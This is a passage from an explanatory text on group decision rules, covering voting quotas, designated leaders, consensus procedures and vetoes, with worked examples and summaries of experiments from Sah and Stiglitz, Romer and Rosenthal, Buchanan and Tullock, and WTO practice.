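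| 6 | 2.5% | 27.0% | 2.3 to 13 |
| 7 | 0.4% | 53.7% | 13 to 69 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 80.4% | 69 to 377 |
| 9 | 0.002% | 96.0% | 377 to 2,050 |

Unanimity lets through only about one wrong change in 50,000, but it also blocks 24 of every 25 right ones. If right and wrong proposals are equally common, the group decides correctly 52 percent of the time under unanimity and 90.1 percent of the time under a majority vote.

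The last column also assumes that right and wrong proposals are equally common. It comes from asking what a group should do when a proposal gets exactly a given number of votes. With eight votes to one, the odds that the change is right are (0.7/0.3)⁷, or about 377 to 1. Insisting on a ninth vote makes sense only if a wrong change would be more than 377 times as bad as a missed opportunity. An old legal maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applying that ten-to-one ratio to this group would justify a quota of six.

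The calculation assumes that votes are independent. If the evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, as in the earlier example, even a nine-to-nothing vote for a change is right only about 90 percent of the time. Someone who thinks a wrong change is 20 times as bad as missing a right one should therefore never accept the group's recommendation, whatever the quota. Dietrich and List make the same point about criminal trials, where even a unanimous jury, however large, may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how much certainty the law demands.

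A firm choosing which projects to fund can approve a bad one or reject a good one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study a committee whose members are each more likely to approve a good project than a bad one. They show that majority voting is best if members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and the average project breaks even. A higher quota is better if the average project loses money and members tend to approve too much. A lower quota is better if the average project makes money and members tend to reject too much. As the committee grows, the best quota rises by less than one vote for each new member. When the two individual errors are equally likely, the best quota as a share of the committee also gets closer to half, so large groups have less reason to depart from majority voting.

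An organisation can build a quota into its structure without holding a vote. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two arrangements of two people. In a hierarchy, both must approve a project. In a polyarchy, either can accept a project, and anything the first rejects goes to the second. If each person independently approves 70 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, the hierarchy accepts 49 percent of good projects and 9 percent of bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts 91 percent of good projects and 51 percent of bad ones.

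| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 49% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 91% | 51% |
| Two hierarchies of two, either of which can accept | 74% | 17% |

The choice between a hierarchy and a polyarchy depends on the projects the two reviewers disagree about. If those projects make money on average, the firm should let either reviewer accept them, and if they lose money, it should require both to agree. Combining the two forms, as in the last row of the table, does better than a single person on both measures. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation could repeat this combination until its screening was almost perfect, and that only the cost of so many reviews prevents it. A hierarchy also saves some effort compared with a committee, because the second person reviews only the projects the first has passed,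 while every committee member reviews every project.

Laboratory results fit the theory well. Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998), in *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, showed groups of five or seven people a noisy display that might contain a signal. Each person voted yes or no, and the experimenters varied how many yes votes the group needed to declare a signal. Groups did best with a simple majority, worse with stricter quotas, and worst under unanimity, which matched the researchers' calculations for ideal groups. As the quota rose, some participants became more willing to vote yes, which departs from sincere voting and partly offsets the effect of a strict rule.

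### Experts and novices

The warning about members who are wrong more often than right matters even for groups of generally competent people, because someone can be right most of the time overall and still be wrong most of the time on one type of case. *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* (Tangen, Kent and Searston, 2020) provides an example.

Researchers asked 36 professional fingerprint examiners from Australian police forces, with about 16 years of experience on average, and 36 novices to judge whether the two prints in each of 48 pairs came from the same finger. Half the pairs did, and the other half were lookalikes found by searching a national database of about 67 million prints for the closest match. Participants had 20 seconds to decide on most pairs. The researchers then drew random groups from the individual answers and took each group's majority view, so the members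 of a group never met.

Under time pressure, experts and novices both recognised 71 percent of the true matches, but the experts wrongly declared a match for only 8.5 percent of the lookalikes, compared with 50 percent for the novices. Majority voting helped the experts with both true matches and lookalikes, and most of the benefit came from the first nine members. It helped the novices recognise true matches but left their false matches at around 50 percent, even in groups of 35, as Condorcet's formula predicts for people who are guessing.

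With no time limit, majorities of three experts raised the share of true matches recognised from 85 to 96 percent and cut false matches from 2.8 percent to zero. Majorities of three novices raised false matches from 60 to 79 percent. An increase fits the theorem, but its size may be partly due to chance. If novices with a 60 percent error rate judged independently, majorities of three would be wrong about 65 percent of the time. Each pair of prints got only three untimed novice judgements, so the 79 percent is 19 pairs out of 24.

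Pooling poor judgements can make false matches more common, and a false match can help to convict an innocent person. Novices under time pressure approve too much, in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, so requiring more votes to declare a match would help. If their errors were independent, a group of nine should require six votes instead of five. Even then, the novices would do far worse than the experts. Among the experts, following the majority also worked better than following the most confident or the most senior member of the group.

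### When members can opt out

Condorcet's formula assumes a fixed set of voters, but in many groups people choose whether to take part. When everyone shares a goal, this choice can help the group, because confident and capable people tend to volunteer their opinions. Kuroda, Takahashi and Kameda (2023), in *Majority rule can help solve difficult tasks*, tested what happens when capable people can earn more by working alone.

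The 63 participants, all university students, saw 30 tilted striped patches in quick succession and judged whether the average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise. The task had four levels of difficulty. In each round, participants could either join a majority vote in a group of 25, which paid 500 yen if the majority was right, or rely on their own answer, which paid about 500 to 1,400 yen if it was right.

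Confident participants were more likely to decide alone instead of voting. More skilled participants and those more willing to take risks also tended to do so, though the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers then drew thousands of simulated groups of 25 from the 63 participants. When everyone had to vote, the majority was right 100 percent of the time at the two easiest levels, 99.7 percent at the third and 82.4 percent at the hardest. Voluntary voters did clearly worse than this on easy tasks, and also worse than the people who had opted out.

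Opting out hurts a vote because it leaves fewer voters and may remove the better ones. To separate these effects, Kuroda and colleagues replaced the voters with an equal number of people chosen at random from the same group. On easy tasks, these random voters did almost as well as the full group, so voluntary voting did worse mainly because good voters had left. On hard tasks, the confident participants mostly chose to vote, the gap between voluntary and compulsory voting shrank, and voluntary majorities could beat those who opted out.

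The pattern is reassuring for groups that vote mainly on hard questions. But the students made each choice separately, without learning how the group had done, whereas members of a real committee would soon notice if voting was costing them money.

### Can a more elaborate rule do better?

A majority vote uses very little of what members know, because a hesitant yes counts as much as a certain one. Even so, majority and plurality votes did about as well as more laborious rules in simulations by Hastie and Kameda. Plurality voting also did as well as comparing every pair of options to find a Condorcet winner, which takes far more work when there are many options. The two methods gave different results in the committee of nine that ranked A, B and C, but groups looking for a correct answer seem to lose little by counting only first choices. Hastie and Kameda found much the same when they combined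 real people's judgements into groups on paper, though this leaves open how the rules compare when members talk first.

A stricter test compares majority voting with the rule that is best in theory. This is possible even when members want different things, if the "right" decision is the one with the largest total benefit. Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, ran such an experiment with 150 participants in Mannheim. Groups of three decided whether to carry out a project that would bring each member a private gain or loss.

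Under the rule that is best in theory, members report their gains and losses, and the group carries out the project if the total is positive. Members also pay or receive money based on the expected effect of their report on the others. With these payments, honesty is each member's best strategy as long as the others are honest too, so the group should always make the right choice. Economists call this the AGV mechanism, after Kenneth Arrow, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. The table gives the average gain per group in euros, first as predicted by theory and then based on what participants did.

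| Possible gains and losses (€) | Majority, theory | Majority, actual | AGV, theory | AGV, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.59 | 1.18 |
| −3, −1, 1, 7 | 3.75 | 3.68 | 4.36 | 3.84 |
| −7, −1, 1, 3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| −3, −2, −1, 7 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 3.28 | 2.93 |

The AGV mechanism fell short of its theoretical value by between 11 and 32 percent in every setting. The most harmful mistakes came from people who reported a gain when they faced a loss, or the reverse. Majority voting came closer to its theoretical value. It also did better than the AGV mechanism in the first setting, where gains and losses were symmetric and the AGV mechanism's theoretical advantage was small.

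The AGV mechanism still did better than majority voting when some members had much more at stake than others. Across all four settings, groups made the right choice in 85 percent of decisions with the AGV mechanism and 77 percent with majority voting, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap was clearest in the last setting, which had one possible gain of €7 and three possible losses, and there the mechanism's extra complexity was worthwhile.

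## When one designated member decides

Majority voting and the AGV mechanism both draw on every member's view. A group can instead put one member in charge, such as a manager, a senior surgeon or, in some groups of AI agents, a model that acts as judge. Some leaders decide alone, some consult the other members first, and some can only propose a decision that the others accept or reject.

### Steps between one decider and the whole group

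In *Leadership and Decision-Making* (1973), Vroom and Yetton described five ways for a manager to handle a decision, ranging from deciding without the staff to deciding jointly with them.

| Style | What the members contribute | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic I | Nothing | The leader |
| Autocratic II | Facts the leader asks for, perhaps without knowing why | The leader |
| Consultative I | Ideas, given to the leader one person at a time | The leader |
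| Consultative II | Ideas, given in a meeting | The leader |
| Group | Ideas and the choice itself | The members, with the leader in the chair |

The leader picks a style by answering seven yes-or-no questions. Does it matter much which option the group chooses? Does the leader know enough to choose well, and is the problem well defined? Do the members have to accept the decision for it to work, and would they accept one the leader made alone? Do they share the organisation's goals, and are they likely to quarrel over the options? Each answer can rule out some styles.

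Suppose the head of a clinic has to choose a new shift system. The nurses know better than the head which shifts cause trouble, so the head should ask them before choosing. Collecting facts from them isn't enough, because the system will fail if they resent it, and they may resent being ordered to adopt it. They also disagree among themselves, so the head should hold a meeting where they have to deal with each other's objections, rather than hear them one by one. If the nurses share the clinic's aims, they should make the choice themselves. If each mostly wants convenient hours, the head should listen and then decide. When the questions leave more than one suitable style, a leader who is short of time can take the one nearest the top of the table.

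The scheme relies on leaders to judge whether they know enough to choose well. When group members share the same interests, one can calculate how much better than the others a leader has to be.

### One good judge against a vote

If the leader of a five-person group is right 80 percent of the time and the other four members are each right 60 percent of the time, with independent errors, the group does better to follow its leader than to take a majority vote. The majority is right when the leader and at least two others are right (probability 0.8 × 0.821), or when the leader is wrong and at least three others are right (probability 0.2 × 0.475), for a total of 75.2 percent.

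The vote does worse because it overrules the leader whenever at least three of the other four members disagree. When exactly three disagree, the leader is still right 64 percent of the time.

If the other four are each right 70 percent of the time, a majority is right 86.3 percent of the time, more often than the leader. The vote and the leader are equally accurate when the others are each right about 64 percent of the time. A majority can also become more accurate than the leader as the group grows. If the others are each right 60 percent of the time, this happens once the group has 13 members.

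All this assumes that the group knows who its best member is. If it picks a leader at random from the original five, that person will be right only 64 percent of the time on average. To beat the majority's 75.2 percent, the group has to pick its best member more than three times out of four. If the five take a test of ten similar questions and the top scorer becomes leader, with ties broken at random, the best member wins only about 61 percent of the time. The resulting leader is right about 72 percent of the time, so the group would still do better to vote.

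Longer track records help a group pick the best member to decide, but groups often choose by confidence or seniority instead. Among the fingerprint examiners, following the most confident or most senior member was less accurate than taking a majority vote.

### Putting the best member in charge

In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) asked groups to find their own best member. In their first experiment, 146 students in Romania imagined they had survived a plane crash in northern Canada and ranked 12 salvaged items by usefulness, first alone and then in 48 groups of about three. The researchers compared the rankings with those of experts.

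Some groups had to agree on the rank of each item before it went into the joint answer. Others had to identify their most capable member and then improve that person's answer. Half the groups were told their rule directly, while the other half read a story about animals and had 15 minutes to devise a rule from it. Among the groups given a story, those that had to agree on each rank read about bees choosing a nest site, and those that had to improve their best member's answer read about ants strengthening the trail of an ant that had found food.

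Neither the rule nor the way the groups received it made a significant difference. Even after discussion, the groups averaged 5.5 points worse than their own best member.

The second experiment, with 333 students in 79 groups at a Dutch university, used a similar task about a crash on the moon.

| What the group received | Group's score compared with its best member's |
|---|---|
| Ant story, pointing to the best member | 3.1 points better |
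| Instruction to collaborate | 1.4 points better |
| Instruction to design a rule for beating the best member | 1.4 points worse |
| No instruction | 2.5 points worse |

The ant-story groups did significantly better than the groups that chose their own rule, but not significantly better than those told to collaborate. A test across all four conditions narrowly missed significance. No group received a plain instruction to build on its best member, so the rule's effect can't be separated from the story's. The results do suggest that some agreed method is better than none. The rule also told groups to improve on their best member's answer, so none of them simply obeyed that person.

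Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, identified the best member before appointing a leader. They ran 42 sessions with 252 Berkeley students, in groups of four or eight, each acting as a central bank. Each game lasted 20 simulated quarters. Players set an interest rate to keep unemployment near 5 percent and inflation near 2 percent, and lost a point for every tenth of a percentage point by which they missed either target. They also lost ten points each time they changed the rate. At some point in the first ten quarters, demand rose or fell permanently, and the players had to detect the change from noisy figures.

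The students played 12 games alone, then 12 as a group, then 12 more alone. Groups could talk freely and decided by majority vote. In 22 of the sessions, the student with the best solo score became the leader. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. On average, the leaders had scored 10.8 points higher than the other members when playing alone. People who did well in the first set of solo games also tended to do well in the last, so the leaders' advantage wasn't just luck.

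| Group | Average solo score beforehand | Group score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, no leader | 78.4 | 87.1 | 8.7 |
| Four, with leader | 75.5 | 84.1 | 8.6 |
| Eight, no leader | 76.8 | 87.1 | 10.3 |
| Eight, with leader | 78.2 | 88.4 | 10.2 |

After Blinder and Morgan allowed for members' ability, groups with leaders scored 0.16 points lower than groups without leaders, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. They also reacted no faster to the shift in demand. Among the groups with leaders, the members' average ability predicted the score much better than the leader's own ability did.

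Blinder and Morgan had expected leaders to help, and they offer several reasons why these didn't. Ties were rare, so the leaders seldom used their one formal power. Everyone had the same goal, so there were no disputes to settle. The leaders had only ninety minutes to earn respect, and the researchers had picked them for their skill at the game, not at managing people. An unofficial leader may also have emerged in some of the groups without a designated leader, since every group had a best player who could speak up without a title. The experiment therefore tests whether the title adds anything. It can't show what would happen if the best player could overrule everyone else, as the chairs of some central bank committees nearly can.

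Relying on one person may also discourage the others from making an effort. Kameda, Tsukasaki and colleagues (2010), in *Democracy Under Uncertainty*, tested this with 180 students at Hokkaido University. Groups of six repeatedly chose one of ten places to hunt and shared the catch equally. Before each set of three hunts, members could pay 3 yen for clues about the places and another 3 yen to vote. In half the groups, the place with the most votes won. In the other half, the computer adopted the choice of whichever voter had been most accurate in 20 practice rounds, so these groups didn't have to work out who was best.

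Members of the voting groups earned significantly more after costs. About half of them were still paying for both clues and a vote at the end, compared with the one in six expected if members acted purely out of self-interest. When the best voter decides, everyone else's effort is wasted. In a simulation of groups of 12 where information cost little, 45 percent of members kept contributing under plurality voting and 39 percent when the best contributor decided.

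In the simulation, if gathering information takes enough effort, fewer than three members contribute. That is too few votes for plurality voting to work well, so following the best contributor gives better results. Kameda and colleagues also point out that voting would have less of an advantage if the best member were nearly perfect and the others much worse.

### A leader who consults

A leader who consults can use what the others know without having to follow the majority. In the group of five, if the other members are right 60 percent of the time, the leader should change his or her mind only when all four disagree. This raises the leader's accuracy from 80 to 80.5 percent, a gain that hardly justifies a meeting. If the others are right 70 percent of the time, the leader should give way whenever at least three of them disagree. A majority vote would overrule the leader in the same cases,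 so consulting and voting are equally accurate. Either way, the leader needs to know roughly how reliable each person is and has to act on it, even when that means admitting a mistake.

The leader also needs honest answers, which members may not give if their goals differ from the leader's. Suppose a director has to set a department's budget. The right figure is equally likely to be anything from zero to £100,000, and only the head of the department knows it. The director wants to match that figure, but the head wants £10,000 more. If the director believes whatever the head reports, the head will add £10,000. If the director expects this and subtracts £10,000, an honest head gets too little, so the head now has a reason to add £20,000. As each adjusts to the other, the director soon learns nothing from exact figures.

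The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that only vague reports are credible in this kind of situation. Here the head can credibly report only whether the department needs less or more than £30,000. The director then sets the budget in the middle of the reported range, at £15,000 or £65,000. A head who needs exactly £30,000 would like £40,000, which is £25,000 away from both budgets, so either report suits them equally. A head who needs less prefers the low budget and one who needs more prefers the high one, so nobody gains by lying.

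With the head's report, the director misses the right figure by £14,500 on average, compared with £25,000 without one. Letting the head set the budget would miss by only £10,000, so the director would do better to hand over the decision than to consult. This is no longer true when the conflict of interest is large enough. If the head wanted £30,000 extra, the director couldn't trust any report and should ignore the head and set the budget at £50,000. That would miss by £25,000 on average, while handing over the decision would miss by £30,000 every time. Real leaders can sometimes check what they hear or remember who misled them last time, and either possibility gives people more reason to be honest.

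Members who want the same thing as their leader may still keep useful information to themselves because nobody realizes it matters. Schippers and Rus (2021), in *Majority Decision-Making Works Best Under Conditions of Leadership Ambiguity*, studied 81 teams, mostly of working professionals, that ran a simulated fruit-juice company for seven weeks. Each team's four members had different jobs, such as purchasing or sales, and received different information. Members answered a questionnaire about how their team made decisions, whether it had a clear leader, and how much they thought the task required sharing and discussing information.

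Having a clear leader had no detectable effect by itself on a team's return on investment, but it seemed to matter in combination with majority voting and how much members saw a need to share information. In teams without a clear leader, more majority voting went with clearly worse results if members saw little need to share information, and with somewhat better results if they saw a need to. In teams with a clear leader, majority voting made no detectable difference in either case. This may be because, as Schippers and Rus suggest, a leader can make up for poor sharing by coordinating the others, but can also get in the way of good sharing by dominating the discussion.

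The study's title overstates these results. Among teams with no clear leader, the improvement in those that valued sharing just missed the usual threshold for significance, and the harm in those that didn't is better supported. On average, only 10 percent of a team's members said their team used majority voting. Members answered the questionnaire after seeing their results from each round, so a disappointing score may have affected their memory of how the team worked.

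### A leader who only proposes

A leader who needs the others' votes has less power than one who can decide alone, but may still get most of what he or she wants. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a single spending figure to voters. Nobody else can propose an alternative, and if a majority rejects the figure, a default spending level takes effect.

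Suppose five members have to set a budget, and their ideal figures, in thousands of pounds, are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10. The member who wants 10 is the leader, and only the leader can propose a figure. If the proposal fails, the budget is 2. Each member votes for whichever of the two figures is closer to their own ideal, and accepts the proposal if both are equally close.

The leader needs two more votes. The member who wants 6 is easy to win over, so the leader has to persuade the median member, who wants 5. The default is 3 away from 5, so the median member will accept anything up to 8, which is also 3 away. The leader proposes 8, and it passes by three votes to two. Four of the five members prefer 5 to 8, but the group never votes on 5.

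A lower default would help the leader even more. With a default of 1, the median member would accept 9, and with a default of 0, the leader could get the full 10. The same logic holds for less regular preferences, as long as they are single-peaked. Romer and Rosenthal prove that lowering a default already below the median never reduces the votes for a given increase, because anyone who prefers the increase to the higher default also prefers it to the lower one. When the default is at or above the median, no increase can win a majority, so the default stays in place.

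Raising the quota weakens the leader, because he or she now has to satisfy members who want less.

| Default | Result with a majority vote | Result if four votes are needed | Result under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under a majority vote, everyone except the leader is better off if the leader may spend 4 without approval than if every pound needs approval. In the table, the budget ends up at 6 in the first case and 10 in the second. Requiring approval for every pound strengthens the leader's position because members who vote no are left with no budget at all.

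Romer and Rosenthal apply this to zero-base budgeting, an idea then popular in Washington, under which government programmes would have to justify their whole budget each time instead of starting from last year's. The aim was to cut waste, but if an agency controls the proposal and legislators are unwilling to close it, a default budget of zero may bring it more money.

The model also applies to replacing an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the highway department can charge for a new one, whereas in a cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters may approve a sum so large that every one of them would prefer a smaller one. The department also doesn't always need the vote of the person whose preferred sum is in the middle. Voters differ in how much they dislike the old bridge and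 an expensive new one, so the decisive voter can change as the old bridge gets worse.

The theory could be tested on Oregon's school districts, which could raise a certain amount in tax each year without a vote but needed voters' approval to raise more. That amount grew by 6 percent a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, so by 1978 it was about 37 times the base. Some districts had a base of zero. If the theory is right, districts that spent a lot in 1916 should have spent less in the 1970s than otherwise similar districts that had spent little, whereas 1916 spending should not matter if districts spent the amount the median voter wanted. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing this test when they published the model.

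Uncertainty about what members want can make a leader more moderate. Suppose the leader's ideal is 10, the default is 2, and the median member's ideal is equally likely to be 4 or 5. A proposal of 8 passes only half the time, and the default stands when it fails, so on average the result is 5 away from the leader's ideal. A proposal of 6 always passes and is only 4 away. A second chance has the opposite effect, at least if members judge each proposal on its own merits, because the leader can propose 8 first and fall back on 6. But members who expect a second vote have a reason to reject the first proposal and wait for a better one. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to uncertain turnout and to a series of votes.

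## Unanimity and consensus procedures

Raising the quota limits what a leader who controls the proposals can get, and under unanimity any member can block a proposal. A consensus procedure also lets everyone help rewrite it.

### How a consensus procedure runs

Groups that decide by consensus range from small voluntary groups and co-operatives to businesses and local communities, according to Seeds for Change's *Short guide to consensus decision making*. The guide describes a typical procedure. Members explain what they need before anyone makes a proposal. They then collect ideas, compare them and combine the useful parts into one proposal. After hearing concerns, they amend it, state the final wording and ask everyone to respond. If the response shows a serious problem, they go back to an earlier stage. Otherwise they work out how to carry out the decision.

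| Response | What the member means | Does the proposal go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | I support this and will help | Yes |
| Reservations | I'm unhappy with this but will let it through, and may help | Yes |
| Standing aside | I won't help, but the rest of you can go ahead | Usually, though the group may rework it |
| Block | I have a fundamental objection | No |

Suppose nine members of a housing co-operative are considering whether to buy a diesel van for £9,000. If the decision requires a unanimous vote and two members vote no, the purchase fails, and the ballots don't show why. In a consensus procedure, the two explain their objections. One can't afford her £1,000 share and the other dislikes diesel. The group changes the proposal to renting an electric van and charging members by the mile. The new proposal goes ahead with seven members in agreement, while the one worried about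 money has reservations and the other stands aside because he doesn't expect to use the van.

If one of the two had opposed any shared vehicle, no amendment would have helped, and the consensus procedure would have ended like the ballot. Seeds for Change therefore recommends that a group consider voting if its members lack a common goal, trust or enough time. Standing aside also has limits. A member can easily stay out of a van scheme, but a safety policy may fail unless everyone follows it.

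### Who can stop a decision?

In the co-operative, any member can block a proposal. Larger bodies that decide by consensus have different rules about this.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. It has no formal membership, so it has no defined set of voters. Its working groups instead look for "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes this as answering objections rather than counting supporters. Resnick advises chairs to ask whether anyone can't live with an option, and why, because asking whether everyone likes it will always produce complaints. The group then either fixes the problem or explains why it isn't worth fixing. If the chair judges that the group has properly considered and answered an objection, work continues even if the objector disagrees, though the objector can appeal.

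Resnick gives two examples in which counting heads would mislead the chair. In one, a hundred people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In the other, someone whose objection has already been answered recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to send messages of support. The chair asks them for new information and gets no reply, so the original decision can stand. Judging objections by their content makes it pointless to pack the meeting, but it gives a lot of power to the chair, who needs enough technical knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one.

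Committees that write international standards combine consensus with voting. Under the joint directives of the two main standards organisations, ISO/IEC (2026), a committee's leaders decide whether there is sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The leaders must try to resolve such opposition, but it is "not akin to a right to veto". If they doubt there is consensus, they can accept a two-thirds vote of the participating members. National standards bodies later vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Negative votes without technical reasons aren't counted.

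Each of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) 166 members has a veto. The WTO has consensus if no member present formally objects (Van den Bossche, 2025, *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*). In 2024, 126 members wanted to add an investment agreement to WTO law that would have bound only those who joined it. India objected because of its wider grievances about how the WTO negotiates, and its objection was enough to stop the agreement from being added. WTO rules allow a vote on many other matters when consensus fails, but members have hardly ever held one.

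| Body | When it has consensus | Can one objector stop a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-operatives and campaign groups | Nobody blocks | Yes |
| IETF working groups | The group has answered every serious objection | Only if the objection remains unanswered |
| International standards committees | No important interest keeps up its opposition | No |
| WTO | No member present formally objects | Yes |

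### What a veto does

Suppose five people own flats in a building that needs a new lift. The lift costs £10,000 and is worth £3,000 to each of them. If they split the cost equally, each pays £2,000 and gains £1,000.

Three owners could use a majority vote to make the other two pay the whole bill, as with the bridge repairs, but under unanimity either of the two could refuse. Van den Bossche reports that African, Caribbean and Pacific states defend the WTO's consensus rule for this reason, arguing that it protects the smallest, poorest and most vulnerable members from more powerful ones.

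But an owner who wants the lift can also use the veto to pay less. If one of the five refuses to pay anything, the other four can pay £2,500 each and still gain £500 each, so they may well give in. If two owners try this, the other three would have to pay about £3,333 each, which is more than the lift is worth to them, so the owners get no lift although all five wanted one.

A veto also favours the default outcome, as with the budgets that survived under unanimity, but sometimes the default is that something ends. Members of the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, serve fixed terms, so without new appointments it has nobody left to hear cases. In April 2025, Colombia proposed on behalf of 130 WTO members to start filling the vacancies. It was the 86th such proposal, and the United States blocked it as it had blocked all the others.

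In 2024, a group of nine members asked the WTO to commit to "responsible consensus", which would mean considering the interests of the whole organisation, making compromises and arguing from facts. Türkiye replied that it was unclear how this would work in practice. The United States supported more tolerance on procedural matters but continued to block the start of the appointments. According to South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), new procedural rules could set notice periods or send deadlocked matters elsewhere, but couldn't change the definition of consensus, which is part of the WTO's founding treaty. Members were still sharply divided at a meeting on 22 July 2026, according to Kanth's *WTO* (2026), a report for the Third World Network.

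### Buchanan and Tullock's two costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock asked which quota a rational person would choose before knowing what the group will decide. A higher quota reduces the losses a member suffers from decisions he or she opposes. These losses reach zero under unanimity because nobody has to consent to a loss. But the time and effort needed to reach agreement rise with the quota, and may rise faster and faster.

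They thought this second cost could become enormous under unanimity, because members would profit from holding out. They wrote that voters' rewards would be "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness" (quoted in Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025, *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*).

The best quota is the one with the lowest total cost. Here are some invented figures for one member of a group of five, in pounds per decision.

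| Quota | Expected loss from decisions the member opposes | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| 4 | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The total is lowest here with a quota of three votes. It would be lowest at four votes (£28) if the losses in the second column were twice as large, and at two (£9) if they were a quarter as large. The model therefore doesn't favour majority voting or any other rule in all cases. Hoffer and Niederjohn give the example of a busy university department, which shouldn't need the consent of half its staff to buy a pot of coffee.

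Members can still lose under unanimity, despite the zero in the second column, because one member's veto can leave others stuck with a bad status quo. Buchanan and Tullock count these missed deals as part of the cost of reaching agreement, which makes that cost hard to measure.

### Letting groups choose their quota

Hoffer and Niederjohn tested the model with 17 groups of five students. In each of nine rounds, a group first chose how many yes votes a decision would need, from one to five. One randomly chosen member then proposed a point on a grid, and everyone voted on it. Each member had a different ideal point and lost money for every unit between it and the group's choice. The proposer paid a fee out of the group's money for each vote he or she checked. If three proposals failed or two minutes ran out, everyone earned nothing for the round.

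The researchers varied the distance penalty and the fee, and told participants the value of each before they chose a quota. The table shows the average number of votes participants wanted to require.

| Penalty per unit of distance | Fee of $2.00 per vote | Fee of $1.00 | Fee of $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.18 | 2.49 | 2.78 |
| $0.25 | 2.16 | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| $0.50 | 2.31 | 2.66 | 3.66 |

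As the model predicts, participants wanted lower quotas when votes were expensive and higher quotas when a bad outcome would cost them more. The price of a vote had the more consistent effect. At $2.00 a vote, making distance five times as costly raised the average quota only from 2.18 to 2.31. No group chose unanimity in any round.

Groups with lower quotas generally earned more. In the first round, groups that required two votes earned $117 on average, compared with $111 for three votes and $74 for four. This is partly because the researchers charged for each vote. Groups also chose their own quotas, so those with high quotas may have differed in other ways. The figures for groups that let the proposer decide alone are doubtful. They include averages of $318 and $178.50, but five people who each started with $30 couldn't have had more than $150 between them.

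The groups failed to reach a decision in only 7 of 153 rounds. Participants couldn't talk, and only one of them could make proposals, so they had little chance to bargain over their votes. The experiment is therefore a better test of how people choose quotas than of how hard it is to win over a holdout.

### Bargaining over shares

Many bargaining experiments use a game in which a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the game continues with another randomly chosen proposer. Suppose three people are dividing £100, and each failure shrinks the sum by a tenth. Anyone who rejects the first offer can expect about a third of the remaining £90, so an offer of £30 should be enough to win that person's vote.

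Under majority voting the proposer needs only one other vote, so he or she can give £30 to one person, keep £70 and leave the third person with nothing. Under unanimity the proposer has to give £30 to each of the others and keeps £40. This split is much more equal. In theory, the first proposal passes under either rule.

In practice, people often reject proposals, and Miller and Vanberg found in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* that individuals were more likely to do so when the group needed everyone's consent. This makes agreement harder still, because unanimity already requires more votes. In a group of three, if the two members other than the proposer each accept an offer with probability 0.8, independently, it passes 96 percent of the time under majority voting and 64 percent under unanimity. If unanimity also lowers that probability to 0.7, the offer passes only 49 percent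 of the time.

A later experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule at both group sizes, but the difference was no greater in large groups. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of discussion before a proposal increased the chance that the game would end with a poor outcome, but groups still talked longer under unanimity than under majority rule.

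Experiments that compare outcomes under majority voting and unanimity give mixed results. Hoffer and Niederjohn describe a 2000 study by James Walker, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues in which groups chose between the two rules. When members had symmetric preferences, groups using unanimity came closer to the largest possible total payoff. In a 2014 study by Keith Dougherty and colleagues, majority groups were more likely to finish with an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among AI players. They changed the status quo in 15 of 24 conflicts under majority voting and only 2 under unanimity, but they harmed excluded players less often under unanimity.

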